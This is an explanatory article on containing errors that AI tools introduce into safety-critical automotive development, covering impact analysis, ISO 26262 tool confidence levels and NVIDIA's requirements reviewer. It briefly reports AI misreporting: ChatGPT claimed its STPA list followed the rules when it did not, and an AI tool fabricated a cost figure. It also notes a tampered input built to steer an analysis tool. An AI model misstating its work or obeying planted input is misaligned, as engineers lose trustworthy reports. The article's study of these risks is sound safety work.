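# Layered mitigation of errors introduced by AI in safety-critical product development

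## AI in safety-critical development and the errors it introduces

Safety-critical products, such as cars, aircraft, trains and infusion pumps, are those that can injure or kill people if they malfunction. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps malfunctions of electrical and software systems from causing unacceptable risk. It relies largely on work products, which are the documents and data that a team produces during development, such as requirements, source files, tests and hazard analyses.

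Companies now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write and check these work products. The models make mistakes and overlook mistakes that people have made. In June 2026, Nicola Di Miscio of the chip maker NVIDIA proposed a way to contain both problems at a London workshop of the ELISA Project (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications). The project works on the use of the Linux operating system in safety-critical products. His proposal covers AI used to develop a product, not AI that runs inside the product, such as a network that recognises pedestrians.

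### From a hazard to a tested product

The definition of functional safety refers to "unacceptable" risk because no product is free of risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Engineers therefore have to decide how much rigour each function needs, and they record the decision as an integrity level. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The label below A is QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary good practice is enough.

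Engineers determine the ASIL in an early step called hazard analysis and risk assessment. They place a malfunction in a driving situation and rate how badly people could be hurt (severity, S), how often the vehicle is in that situation (exposure, E), and how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm (controllability, C). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. The worst rating on every scale (S3, E4, C3) gives ASIL D, and each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level, through C, B and A to QM.

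One braking requirement illustrates the steps from hazard to vehicle test. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, developed an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front by working the throttle and the brake. They required acceleration and braking to stay below 5 metres per second squared unless the car applies its emergency brake. Their stated reason was to keep manoeuvres physically possible, but a safety engineer could arrive at a similar limit from a hazard, since a cruise control that brakes very hard on a motorway for no reason leaves the driver behind little time to react. The ratings for that hazard give an ASIL. The team then writes a safety goal (no hard braking without an emergency) and turns it into a software requirement with a numerical limit. A programmer writes code that caps the brake command. Static analysis tools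 check the code without running it, for instance for breaches of MISRA, a set of coding rules common in the car industry. Unit tests call the function with chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the requirement. Finally, a simulated or real car follows another while instruments record the deceleration.

Each of these steps relies on the one before it. If someone rates the hazard too low, or types 8 where the analysis called for 5, a team can do all the later work perfectly and still deliver a dangerous car. Engineers draw the sequence as a V, with specification and design down the left side and testing up the right. The arrangement is meant to help them find errors early. The National Academies note that errors found late in design cost far more to fix than errors caught in the requirements.

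### The proposal

Di Miscio argued for three layers of protection against the errors that AI brings into this chain. Impact analysis traces how a possible error by the AI tool would affect later work products and the finished product. At human checkpoints, work stops until a named, competent person has decided on it. Guidance from standards supplies the rules under which a company may rely on a development tool. He also preferred that companies tune AI defect-finding tools to miss as few defects as possible, even if the tools raise more false alarms. His reason, quoted in the ELISA Project's recap of the workshop, was "better an annoying alert than an invisible defect."

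*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026), the slides for the talk, illustrates the idea with an NVIDIA tool that reviews software requirements. It relies on a distinction between AI generators, which write or change work products, and AI reviewers, which report suspected defects but cannot change the work product. Di Miscio and Saracino want companies to deploy reviewers first and allow generators only once the reviewers are reliable enough to check them. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*. They expect low risks from systems that alert engineers to potential errors and high risks from systems that design products on their own.

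AI can leave a defect in a product in two ways. An introduced error is a defect that an AI tool puts into a work product, as when a generator writes 8 instead of 5 in a braking requirement. A masked error is an existing defect that remains because an AI tool failed to report it or led people to stop looking. If a tired engineer typed the 8, an AI reviewer that passes the requirement doesn't make things worse by itself. It does harm if the engineer's colleagues see the clean report and skip the careful reading they would otherwise have done, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Generators can also mask errors, for example by writing tests that make the code look verified but never exercise the braking limit.

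A reviewer's verdict on any one spot in a work product can turn out in four ways:

| | There is a defect | There is no defect |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer reports one** | Correct report | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The reviewer reports nothing** | Missed defect (false negative) | Correct silence |

The table can be summarised by two ratios, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real defects. If a specification has 20 defects and the reviewer files 30 reports, of which 18 are right, its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its precision is 18/30, or 60%. The engineers get 12 false alarms, and the reviewer misses 2 defects. Di Miscio in effect accepts lower precision to get higher recall.

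### What the errors look like

The simplest kind of error is a false statement. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, described a simple water heater to ChatGPT and asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water dangerously hot. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but in its explanation it also said that the valve has no effect on the temperature of the outgoing water. This is false, because water flowing in cools the tank. The error does no harm if an engineer uses only the answer, but an engineer who relies on the explanation to work out what happens if the valve sticks shut will start from a false assumption.

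An invented fact is harder to spot because nothing in the surrounding text contradicts it. At the London workshop, Eli Gurvitz, who spoke about sorting the millions of coding-rule violations in the Linux kernel, warned his audience to disregard a cost comparison connected with his talk. An AI search tool had fabricated the figure while he was preparing his slides. The equivalent in a safety analysis is a citation of a standard that does not exist. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the familiar failures, and the paper's own analysis tool checks every standard it cites against a reference list.

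Omissions read even better. In an example from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, the experts' description of a hazard has a car unexpectedly producing drive force on a downhill urban road and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version has a car unexpectedly accelerating on a straight urban road and hitting the vehicle ahead. The slope and the distance are gone, and both bear on whether the driver could have stopped. (The example is not entirely fair to the model. The distance stood in the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it, but the slope does not appear there.)

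Contradictions between work products can be hard to notice because each document can look sensible alone. Suppose one generator writes cruise-control code that applies the deceleration limit of 5 metres per second squared at all times, and a second derives the tests from this code instead of the requirement. The tests pass, but the car brakes at little more than half its capacity in an emergency, the one case the requirement exempts. Kirchner and Knoll's own evaluation, which people wrote, contains something similar. It lists as a success that deceleration stayed within the limit "even under emergency conditions". This may be harmless, because a separate emergency-braking function could take over, but anyone comparing the requirement with the test report should ask about it.

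AI output can also change from run to run. Tetteh and colleagues automated Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which searches for commands that become dangerous in some circumstances, such as a brake command that comes too late. They had two older OpenAI models analyze the tool's own design without special instructions. Three runs that differed only in their random seed gave an average of 143 unsafe commands, with a standard deviation of 26. Adding a long list of written principles to the prompt reduced the standard deviation to about 2 and the average to 97. On ordinary hardware, including an automatic emergency brake, most models gave fairly consistent results across seeds. The choice of model mattered much more. For the same three systems, GPT-4o listed 45 unsafe commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a company that changes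 its model can evidently expect a different safety analysis.

### How often AI output is wrong

Researchers have measured different things on different tasks, so there is no single error rate. The results from before 2025 are poor, though now dated. Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater; 64% of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose with the heater's complexity, from about 11% for the simplest version to about 36% for the most complex, which was still only a tank with a few valves and a heat exchanger. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and concluded that using it without human intervention may be inadequate. MIT's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describes an attempt to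 analyse a satellite in which ChatGPT produced no hazard that met the method's definition. When asked to try again, it produced a list that still broke the rules but claimed to follow them.

Siddique's theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, *The Competence Shadow* (2026), collects several further results. Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe commands ChatGPT-4 proposed. S. Qi and colleagues (2025) tested four leading models on HAZOP, a hazard study from the process industries, and judged only 19% to 37% of the scenarios valid. Collier and colleagues (2025) found the models adequate at suggesting hazards but weak at quantitative risk assessment. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini do whole assessments alone and found weaknesses in both.

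Newer models still have this problem. Wu and colleagues assembled 3,000 hazard cases from real automotive projects, all involving the same malfunction (a car that produces drive force when it should not), and tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model saw three worked examples before it answered. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each integrity level and averages the results, so rare levels count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5.5 had the best score for the ASIL, 0.261, and matched the experts' level in 41.5% of cases. A few fixed rules without AI scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Human disagreement cannot explain much of the gap between the models and the experts, since two engineers who independently reviewed the same case agreed about 90% of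 the time.

The direction of a rating error also matters. In one example, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The experts rated controllability C1, which gives ASIL B, but the model rated it C3, which gives ASIL D. This mistake costs money because the team now builds to a stricter level than it needs. Rating a hazard too low removes protection. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that experts had placed at ASIL A, B or C came out as QM, which requires no special safety measures. The share rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, a common technique for improving answers.

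Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but fail at the ratings. The paper's scores suggest some caution about the descriptions too. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but when their causal chains from malfunction to accident were compared with the experts', the best score was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test covered only one malfunction and general-purpose models, so a company that built a dedicated tool might do better.

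Errors in AI-generated code are easier to catch than errors in a hazard analysis, mainly because machines can check code. Kirchner and Knoll generated their cruise control with a small 2024 model that runs on a company's own computers and solves 88.4% of the short exercises in a standard programming test. The model needed 16.3 attempts on average to get the cruise-control function through all the static checks and unit tests, and half of those attempts went on the unit tests. The versions that passed kept to the braking limit in simulation. The raw error rate was therefore high, but the automatic checks removed many of the errors, at least within what they covered. Siddique points out that a compiler either accepts or rejects code, whereas a safety analysis rarely has one correct answer that a program could verify, and nobody can prove before the product is in use that the list of hazards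 is complete. A person therefore has to catch errors of the kind that Wu and colleagues measured.

### Why companies use AI all the same

Developers use AI in safety-critical work partly to save time. Identifying a reasonably complete set of hazards usually takes expert workshops and several rounds of review. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes this as a bottleneck that gets worse as systems grow more complex. Carmakers also change software after a car is sold. In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, a study from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) want AI to write driving code because a manufacturer that learns of a new dangerous situation on the road has to update its cars quickly. Their system tests each version of the code in simulated critical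 traffic scenarios and feeds the failures back to the model before an engineer spends time on it.

Di Miscio and Saracino also argue from scale, and their case for AI reviewers rests mainly on this argument. Finding contradictions means comparing work products in pairs, and *n* work products form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A project with 5,000 work products has 12,497,500 pairs, and doubling the number of work products roughly quadruples the number of pairs. At one minute per pair, a single engineer would need about 26,000 working days to compare them all. In their slides, they cite tens of millions of pairs and tens of thousands of engineering days, and conclude that automation is necessary for compliance.

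The arithmetic is right, but the comparison with manual work makes automation look better than it is, because no company compares every pair. Most pairs are unrelated (a cruise-control test and the specification of a window motor, for example), and engineers keep traceability links that record which requirement belongs to which code and which test. If each of the 5,000 work products had ten such links, there would be 25,000 pairs to check, which would take about 52 working days at the same pace. The larger number does include pairs that contradict each other but that nobody thought to link. Human reviewers have little chance of finding those by following the links. AI is unreliable, but it doesn't tire and might find some of them.

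Better models would reduce these problems but not eliminate them. Göpfert and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as errors become rarer, which makes any particular error less likely to be caught. The working position at the London workshop, as the speaker Olivier Charrier framed it, was therefore modest: developers should use AI, keep a human in the loop, and claim no credit for the AI's output until the standards for qualifying tools cover AI.

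## Impact analysis: how an AI error could reach the product

Developers who claim no credit for an AI tool's output still have to decide how much checking it needs. They use impact analysis to decide this for one tool in one use. They assume the tool has made an error, trace the error through the later work products to the finished product, and look for the points where a person or a check would stop it.

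The practice is older than language models. *LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (2025), by Urribarri, a safety engineer at Woven by Toyota, describes it for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. For each use of the tool, engineers ask what could go wrong, how that would affect the final system, and whether they can reduce the risk, for example by checking the tool's inputs or outputs by hand. Urribarri calls this a "simplified dysfunctional analysis". It helps engineers understand and manage how defects in the tool could become defects in the product, without proving that the tool is safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), a non-binding guide from the German car industry's association, the VDA, describes a similar order for AI development tools. Engineers first identify the risks of the development tasks, then evaluate the tool and decide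 whether it needs qualification.

Safety engineers also use "impact analysis" for what is better called change impact analysis, which starts from a known modification to the product. If a carmaker lowers the cruise control's braking limit from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the team follows the traceability links from that requirement and lists the code, tests and safety analyses that it has to redo. In the impact analysis of an AI tool, nobody has seen the error yet and it could be anywhere in the output, so engineers work through kinds of error instead. When a company replaces the language model inside a tool, no product requirement changes, so a change impact analysis of the product would list nothing to redo. The team still has to redo the tool's impact analysis, because the new model may miss different defects.

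### NVIDIA's reviewer of software requirements

Di Miscio and Saracino illustrated impact analysis with DCCC-SRS, an AI reviewer for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for computers in cars. SRS stands for software requirements specification, the document that lists what the software must do. DCCC stands for the four properties the tool checks: decomposition (whether the detailed requirements add up to the higher-level ones they came from), correctness, completeness and consistency.

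They divide the tool's processing into eight phases. A phase is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output.

| Phase | What happens | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service starts and loads its configuration | Deterministic |
| 2 | It receives a review request and checks that the request is valid | Deterministic |
| 3 | It fetches the requirements from a knowledge base | Deterministic |
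| 4 | It loads the texts into a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning | Hybrid |
| 5 | It combines the input data for the analysis | Hybrid |
| 6 | Specialised AI agents analyse the requirements in several stages | Dominated by the language model |
| 7 | It writes the results in a fixed format and stores them | Deterministic |
| 8 | It enters the results and review records in an analytics database | Deterministic |

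This breakdown shows engineers where ordinary software testing is enough. Deterministic software can be wrong, but it repeats the same error under the same conditions. If a program cuts off every requirement after 200 characters, one test with a long requirement exposes the fault, and the fault stays fixed once repaired. Engineers can infer much less about the next run from a correct phase 6 result.

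Suppose the cruise-control requirement goes through this tool with 8 typed in place of 5. Phase 3 fetches the requirement and the safety goal behind it, and phases 4 and 5 give both to the model. In phase 6 the model should detect that a limit of 8 allows harder braking than the analysis behind the goal permits, and phases 7 and 8 should report that finding to the engineer. A failure in any of these phases can leave the 8 in the specification.

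### Four ways the reviewer can fail

Di Miscio and Saracino list four risks, R1 to R4. Malformed input from the knowledge base (R1) arises in phase 3. The reviewer may then raise false alarms, miss defects or receive text that makes no sense, and they list corrupted requirements and wasted resources as the consequences. They rely on the user and the tool that supplies the input to prevent the problem, and on DCCC-SRS to detect it. A standard document format helps because software can reject whatever does not fit. Format checks work well on garbled text but would have more trouble with a braking requirement that is missing its last clause, the exemption for emergencies, because the remainder is still a grammatical sentence.

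Malformed output (R2) arises in phase 8. The results file can be corrupted, or a flag can flip so that the database shows no defect where the model found one. The defences are the user, checks at the interface between DCCC-SRS and the database, and detection in the database tool. Di Miscio and Saracino describe the impact as lost time, because the user has to abort the review. This is right for a corrupted file, but a flipped flag gives the user no reason to abort. It has the same effect as a missed defect, so its impact should include safety as well.

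False alarms (R3) come from the language model in phase 6. They waste time, and Di Miscio and Saracino note that they could also affect safety, because an engineer may misinterpret the finding. For instance, the reviewer cannot edit the specification, but it might wrongly report that the emergency exemption contradicts the braking limit. If the engineer believes the report and deletes the exemption, the car will brake too gently in an emergency.

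Missed defects (R4) also arise in phase 6. The model's output omits the error, so it stays in the specification and the team discovers it late, which causes rework and possibly a safety impact. Di Miscio and Saracino give the same three defences for R3 and R4: mitigation inside the tool, guardrails in the workflow, and detection by later development activities.

Later activities catch errors in code better than errors in requirements. For R4, the code and the tests both take the 8 from the specification, so those tests cannot reveal the error. To find it, someone has to compare the requirement with the hazard analysis again, or measure the car's braking against the safety goal rather than the software requirement. "Detected late" is therefore the better outcome for R4; the worse one is that the team does not detect the error before the car is on the road.

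None of the four risks originates in the hybrid phases, 4 and 5, although Di Miscio and Saracino call for an error analysis of every phase. An error in these phases could let a serious defect through. If the vector store search fails to return the safety goal, the model has nothing to compare the 8 with and does not flag it. To the engineer, this looks like an ordinary missed defect, but a better language model would not have prevented it. A complete analysis would list this failure with its own defence, such as a deterministic check that every requirement reaches the model together with its parent.

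### From the risks to a tool confidence level

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a procedure for turning such an analysis into a rating, the tool confidence level (TCL). *ISO 26262 Essentials*, an introduction by Iskande published by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains the two judgements used to determine the rating.

Tool impact (TI) is about whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. Engineers choose TI1 if they can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) is about how confident they are that the development process will prevent or detect the malfunction and the wrong output that follows. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3. The two combine as follows:

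| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (anything less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1 (no possible impact)** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2 (possible impact)** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the company has to produce evidence that it can rely on the tool. According to Urribarri, the tool confidence level measures how much trust the company needs to place in the tool, so a higher level calls for more evidence. The name is confusing because it sounds like a measure of the confidence the tool has earned. The product's integrity level (ASIL) matters later, when the company chooses a qualification method, but has no part in this table.

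According to itemis' *Tool qualification*, a software vendor's glossary, a tool's rating depends on the specific use case, and the company that uses the tool in its safety work is responsible for the rating. Two companies can therefore correctly give the same AI reviewer different ratings. Other standards have their own scales. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* lists three categories in the general standard IEC 61508 and five levels in aviation.

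Di Miscio and Saracino expect DCCC-SRS to be rated TI2, because it can influence safety-related requirements even though it can't change them. They also expect a TD1 rating for detection, which would give TCL1, so the tool would need no qualification. Their condition is that DCCC-SRS is used as an assistance tool and never as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. Its findings can support an argument whose main evidence is human review.

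### Whether the reviewer can keep its TD1 rating

TI2 is hard to dispute, so the result depends on TD1, which Di Miscio and Saracino base on four kinds of measure: mitigation in the tool's design, detection of input and output errors, workflow guardrails, and later development activities. Most of these give limited protection against missed defects. Better design makes misses rarer but does not reveal those that still occur. Input and output checks find malformed data, but they would pass an empty list of findings because it is well formed. Later activities may carry a wrong requirement forward, as with the limit of 8. Much therefore depends on the workflow, and above all on engineers reading the requirements as carefully as they would without the tool.

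The same slides list automation bias among the reviewer's risks, along with complacency caused by false negatives. This makes the argument circular, because human review is the main reason to expect that the team will catch the tool's misses, and the tool may weaken that review.

Suppose a specification has 100 defects and engineers working alone would find 80, leaving 20. An AI reviewer with a recall of 70% reports 70, which the engineers correct, leaving 30. If the engineers still find 80% of the remaining defects, they find 24 and leave 6. If the clean reports make them less attentive and they find only 10 of the 30, they leave 20, as many as without the tool. If they find fewer than 10, the AI reviewer has made the specification worse, even though every one of its 70 reports was correct. A later section covers the evidence on how people behave in this position. For the classification,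 it is enough that TD1 requires high confidence, which an assessor can't get from an instruction to stay attentive.

NVIDIA could reasonably defend TD1 if engineers complete and record their own review before they see the AI's report. The report then cannot influence their review, and they have the same chance as before of finding whatever the tool misses. NVIDIA could therefore argue that its process detects the tool's errors as well as it detects human ones. But under this arrangement the tool only adds a second check and saves no review time.

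Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* points out that a company whose tool is rated TCL1, and so needs no qualification, must not rely on the tool and has to verify its output by hand. This can cost more than qualifying the tool. Validas sells tool qualification, so this conclusion suits its business, but the reasoning holds regardless. In the paper's examples, tools that train an AI model often reach TCL1 because later checks catch their mistakes, while tools that verify a model typically need TCL3 because their errors can mask real defects. The comparison with DCCC-SRS is imperfect, since the results of those verification tools determine whether a model is good enough to release, whereas with DCCC-SRS an engineer makes the decision. The comparison is closer when an engineer approves a requirement mainly because the report is clean.

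The case for TD1 also conflicts with the argument that projects need AI because they contain too many pairs of work products for people to compare. When only the AI compares a pair, no human review can catch what it misses. If the company makes no claim about those pairs, it loses nothing, because nobody would have compared them anyway. But if it wants to claim that its work products are consistent, its only evidence for most pairs is that the AI reported no inconsistency, and the TCL1 condition rules out relying on that. TD1 therefore suits a tool that gives a second opinion on requirements engineers have read, but not one that does comparisons people have no time for.

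### What follows if detection is only TD2

With TI2 and TD2, the reviewer is classified as TCL2, so the company has to qualify it. With TD3, it would be TCL3. Iskande describes four qualification methods, each of which is difficult to apply to a language model.

A company can cite a tool's successful past use as evidence, provided that the tool served the same purpose in comparable conditions. But companies replace language models every few months, and a record with one model is weak evidence about its successor. The company can also evaluate how the supplier developed the tool. NVIDIA could document this for the software around the model, but a tool maker that buys its model from another company usually knows little about how that company trained it. The company can similarly show that the supplier developed the tool to a safety standard. This could work for the deterministic phases, which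 are ordinary software, but not for phase 6.

The remaining method is validation, in which the company tests the tool and shows that the errors it analysed either do not occur or get detected. Itemis counts this among the preferred methods for high classifications. A compiler can sometimes come close to having none of these errors, but a language model will certainly miss some defects, so the company would have to measure how many and argue that the rest of the process catches them. At the same London workshop, Charrier (2026, *AI-Based Tooling*) doubted that this fits existing practice, because AI results are approximations and qualification assumes predictable tools. He also asked whether anyone can estimate the number of false positives and false negatives. Engineers can estimate these numbers by testing the AI reviewer on requirements with known defects, though the result applies only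 to defects like the ones in the test.

A company could also try to restore TD1 by checking the tool's output instead of the tool itself. A note below Iskande's article says developers can generate the same output with different tools and compare the results, or test the output later in development. According to the note, people revising IEC 61508 want to make this option more explicit. The approach suits generators, because their output can be tested. When an AI reviewer reports nothing, there is no output to test, so the only way to check the result is to review the requirement again. A second, different AI reviewer could do this with little effort, but it helps only to the extent that it catches defects the first one misses.

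### The origin of the "AI tool usage" class

Di Miscio and Saracino's classification includes an entry for AI tool usage (AI-TU), which is not in ISO 26262. They place DCCC-SRS in class AI-TU1, meaning lower AI-related risk, reasoning that its effect on safety is indirect and its AI phases cannot modify the specification. They do not say where the class comes from.

The nearest published scheme is in the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. It sorts AI by usage level. At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system itself, and at level B, developers use it only during development. At level C, it plays no part in a safety function but can affect one indirectly, and at level D, it has no effect. Levels A and B are each split into grade 1, where the AI can make decisions automatically,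 and grade 2, where it cannot. DCCC-SRS would fall under B2.

AI-TU1 can't simply be one of these levels renamed, because the digit 1 marks the more critical use in the technical report but the less critical one in AI-TU1. The slides' reason, an indirect impact on safety, also resembles level C more than level B.

A more likely source is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of specifications on functional safety and AI that was still in draft in 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry for Part 1, lists the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions as part of its scope. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from the London workshop, points to an Appendix C of ISO 22440 on classifying and qualifying AI tools. A year earlier, Validas' *Oscar Slotosch Leads Germany's Delegation for AI Tool Qualification* (2025) reported that the countries involved disagreed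 on whether other standards should refer to the appendix or the working group should revise it. ISS's *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, the Serbian standards institute's entry for Part 3, shows that a voting and comment period closed on 10 April 2026.

The subject and timing fit, but the link between AI-TU and Appendix C is an inference, and the class could also be NVIDIA's own. Either way, the tool confidence level is the same, because it depends only on TI and TD.

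### The same analysis for an AI generator

An AI generator that writes software requirements from higher-level ones could use much the same eight phases, except that the model drafts requirements in phase 6 and phase 8 puts the drafts into the specification. The four risks then have different effects. If the input arrives without the emergency exemption (R1), the generator writes a requirement without it. If the output loses a digit or a clause (R2), the error is in the specification and not just in a report about it. A false alarm (R3) corresponds to an unnecessary requirement, and a missed defect (R4) corresponds to a wrong or missing requirement.

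ISO 26262 gives the generator and the reviewer the same tool impact rating, TI2, because TI2 covers both tools that introduce errors and tools that fail to detect them. Their usage levels under TR 5469 can differ. Validas assigns B1 to AI that influences code or tests entering the product, and B2 to AI that assists engineers.

The more important change is in error detection. Ignoring an AI reviewer leaves the specification as good as the engineers made it, whereas an unchecked generated specification is only as good as the generator made it. Human review is also harder. With DCCC-SRS, an engineer has already thought about each requirement while writing it, but the person who checks a generated requirement may be the first to think about it, and has to find omissions in a text that seems complete. Tests derived from the generated requirements will confirm their errors, just as tests confirmed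 the 8. A company could still justify TD1 if experts compared every generated requirement with the hazard analysis and also searched for missing ones, but this would take much of the time the generator saved. With lighter checking, TD2 or TD3 is more realistic, and the generator needs qualification.

Di Miscio and Saracino want AI reviewers to provide part of this checking. In their plan, generators work behind deterministic controls, AI reviewers examine the output, and humans oversee both. The reviewer DCCC-SRS can have TCL1 as long as nobody relies on it. Once a company cites the reviewer as a safeguard against the generator's errors, it is relying on the reviewer, and the use case is no longer the one it classified. The company then has to classify the reviewer again, and probably qualify it. Meeting Di Miscio and Saracino's condition that reviewers become reliable first therefore requires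 the kind of evidence that TCL1 currently makes unnecessary.

An AI reviewer can also become a generator if it fixes the faults it finds. *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (2026) proposes a first pass in which a language model scans draft requirements, tags those that may be hard to verify, and resolves certain faults on its own, including ambiguity and requirements that state more than one thing. An engineer then reviews the items the AI flagged. These repairs can change what a requirement means. The braking requirement, for example, states a limit and an exemption, and a model that splits it into two requirements may produce one that forbids hard braking without exception. If the engineer looks only at flagged items, nobody checks an unflagged rewrite. A tool that rewrites requirements therefore needs the impact analysis of a generator, even if its makers call it a reviewer.

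### A hazard analysis of the tool itself

DCCC-SRS's risk table follows data through the tool. In July 2026, Tetteh and colleagues took another approach, which they call meta-STPA. They applied STPA, the hazard analysis that their AI tool automates, to the tool itself, including the people who operate it.

STPA starts from controllers, the parts of a system that give commands or make decisions. Tetteh and colleagues identified five: the language model, the layer of automatic checks, the part that compares answers from several models, the gate that controls report exports, and the engineer on call. They considered four ways each action of each controller could be unsafe. The controller might fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long.

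One identified hazard is that someone emails a report while the automatic checks still show errors. The tool must therefore block the PDF and the email until no errors remain, or until an engineer overrides the block and writes down why. It always saves a plain version of the report, because the engineer needs to read a faulty analysis to repair it.

The comparison between models posed a less obvious hazard. The tool originally matched items by their identifiers, so two models that gave the same controller different names appeared to disagree completely. A warning that always shows 100% disagreement is useless to an engineer. The constraint requires the tool to compare content instead. It divides the number of words two items share by the number of distinct words across both, and accepts a match above 0.4. "Driver brake controller" and "brake controller unit" share two of four distinct words,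 so they score 0.5 and match. This method is still crude. A comparison based on meaning produced match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of item.

In another case, an outsider tries to steer the analysis by tampering with the system description that the tool reads. The tool therefore has to treat every external description as untrusted data. A reviewer such as DCCC-SRS is exposed to the same risk through its knowledge base. This risk goes beyond the malformed input of R1, because manipulated text can be correctly formatted. The analysis led to eight constraints in total. The others include logging every call to the model and recording which model version produced which result.

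Tetteh and colleagues tested whether AI models would arrive at the same eight constraints when they analysed the tool's design. Keyword searches of the output showed that a pair of Anthropic models covered all eight and a pair of older OpenAI models covered three. This is weak evidence that the models derived the constraints, because their instructions already contained them. A run of the older pair without such instructions is more convincing because it covered six of the eight, although the average over three runs was 4.7. The constraints also seem specific to AI tools, since the search found only one of them, once and by accident, in 13 analyses of an automatic emergency brake.

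A further test used 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations or skipped categories. A separate list of 21 principles for writing the analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight constraints made no significant difference. Single requests do not exercise the log or the export gate, so this result is not evidence against the constraints, but their benefit remains untested. No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses, so it is unknown whether a tool built this way overlooks fewer hazards.

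Meta-STPA is attractive for DCCC-SRS because it treats the engineer as a controller whose actions can be unsafe like any other controller's. The table of R1 to R4 includes people among the defences and as those who bear the consequences. In meta-STPA, approving a requirement is an unsafe action if the engineer approves it unread because the AI's report showed no problems. None of the eight published constraints covers this case, although two of the 21 principles have the tool ask engineers to review and challenge its results. A meta-STPA analysis of DCCC-SRS would list automation bias as a hazard and would have to derive a constraint from it, for instance that engineers record their own verdict before they see the report.

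## What the standards require of AI used as a development tool

A team that derives such a constraint can also drop it when a deadline approaches. Guidance from standards, the third layer of Di Miscio's proposal, makes that harder by specifying which checks a company must carry out before it can claim conformity, how independent the checkers must be, and what evidence an assessor accepts. Standards become binding in practice, though they are not laws, when a customer writes them into a contract or a regulator treats them as the normal way to meet a legal duty.

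IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 descends, requires more independent assessment as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, the lowest of the four levels, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires someone other than the author to verify many items in the most critical software, and it allows a tool to do this instead of a person. That wording dates from 2011 and fits AI badly. If one engineer has a language model write the code and a second has the same model write the tests, the engineers are independent, but the code and tests come from the same model.

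Standards help catch defects by requiring someone to look for them, but a company can complete the paperwork without anyone looking properly. If the braking requirement has 8 where the hazard analysis called for 5, the car will brake too hard even if the company has classified its AI tool correctly, collected the right signatures and archived every record. The ELISA Project's recap of the London workshop reports a warning from the speaker Nicole Pappler that AI can quickly produce a plausible safety manual of 20 to 30 pages that may not cover the right assumptions. An assessor who only checks that the manual exists will miss this problem.

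### One test generator under three frameworks

Suppose an AI generator writes unit tests for the brake-command function from its requirement. It can mask a defect by never testing a command above the limit, or by taking the expected results from the code instead of the requirement. The evidence a company must provide before relying on these tests depends on the industry.

IEC 61508 covers such programs as off-line support tools, meaning tools that cannot directly influence the safety-related system while it runs. It sorts them into three classes:

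- **T1** tools produce nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. A text editor is an example.
- **T2** tools support testing or verification. An error in the tool can leave a defect undetected but cannot create one in the code. Static analysis tools belong here.
- **T3** tools produce output that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code, as a compiler does.

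The test generator is a T2 tool. Part 3 of the standard requires the company to justify its choice of tool, to have documentation that defines the tool's behaviour and limits, and to assess how much the project relies on the tool and how it could fail. The company must take measures against any failure that could affect the software. Only T3 tools need evidence that they conform to their specification. If that evidence is missing, the company needs effective measures to control the faults the tool may cause.

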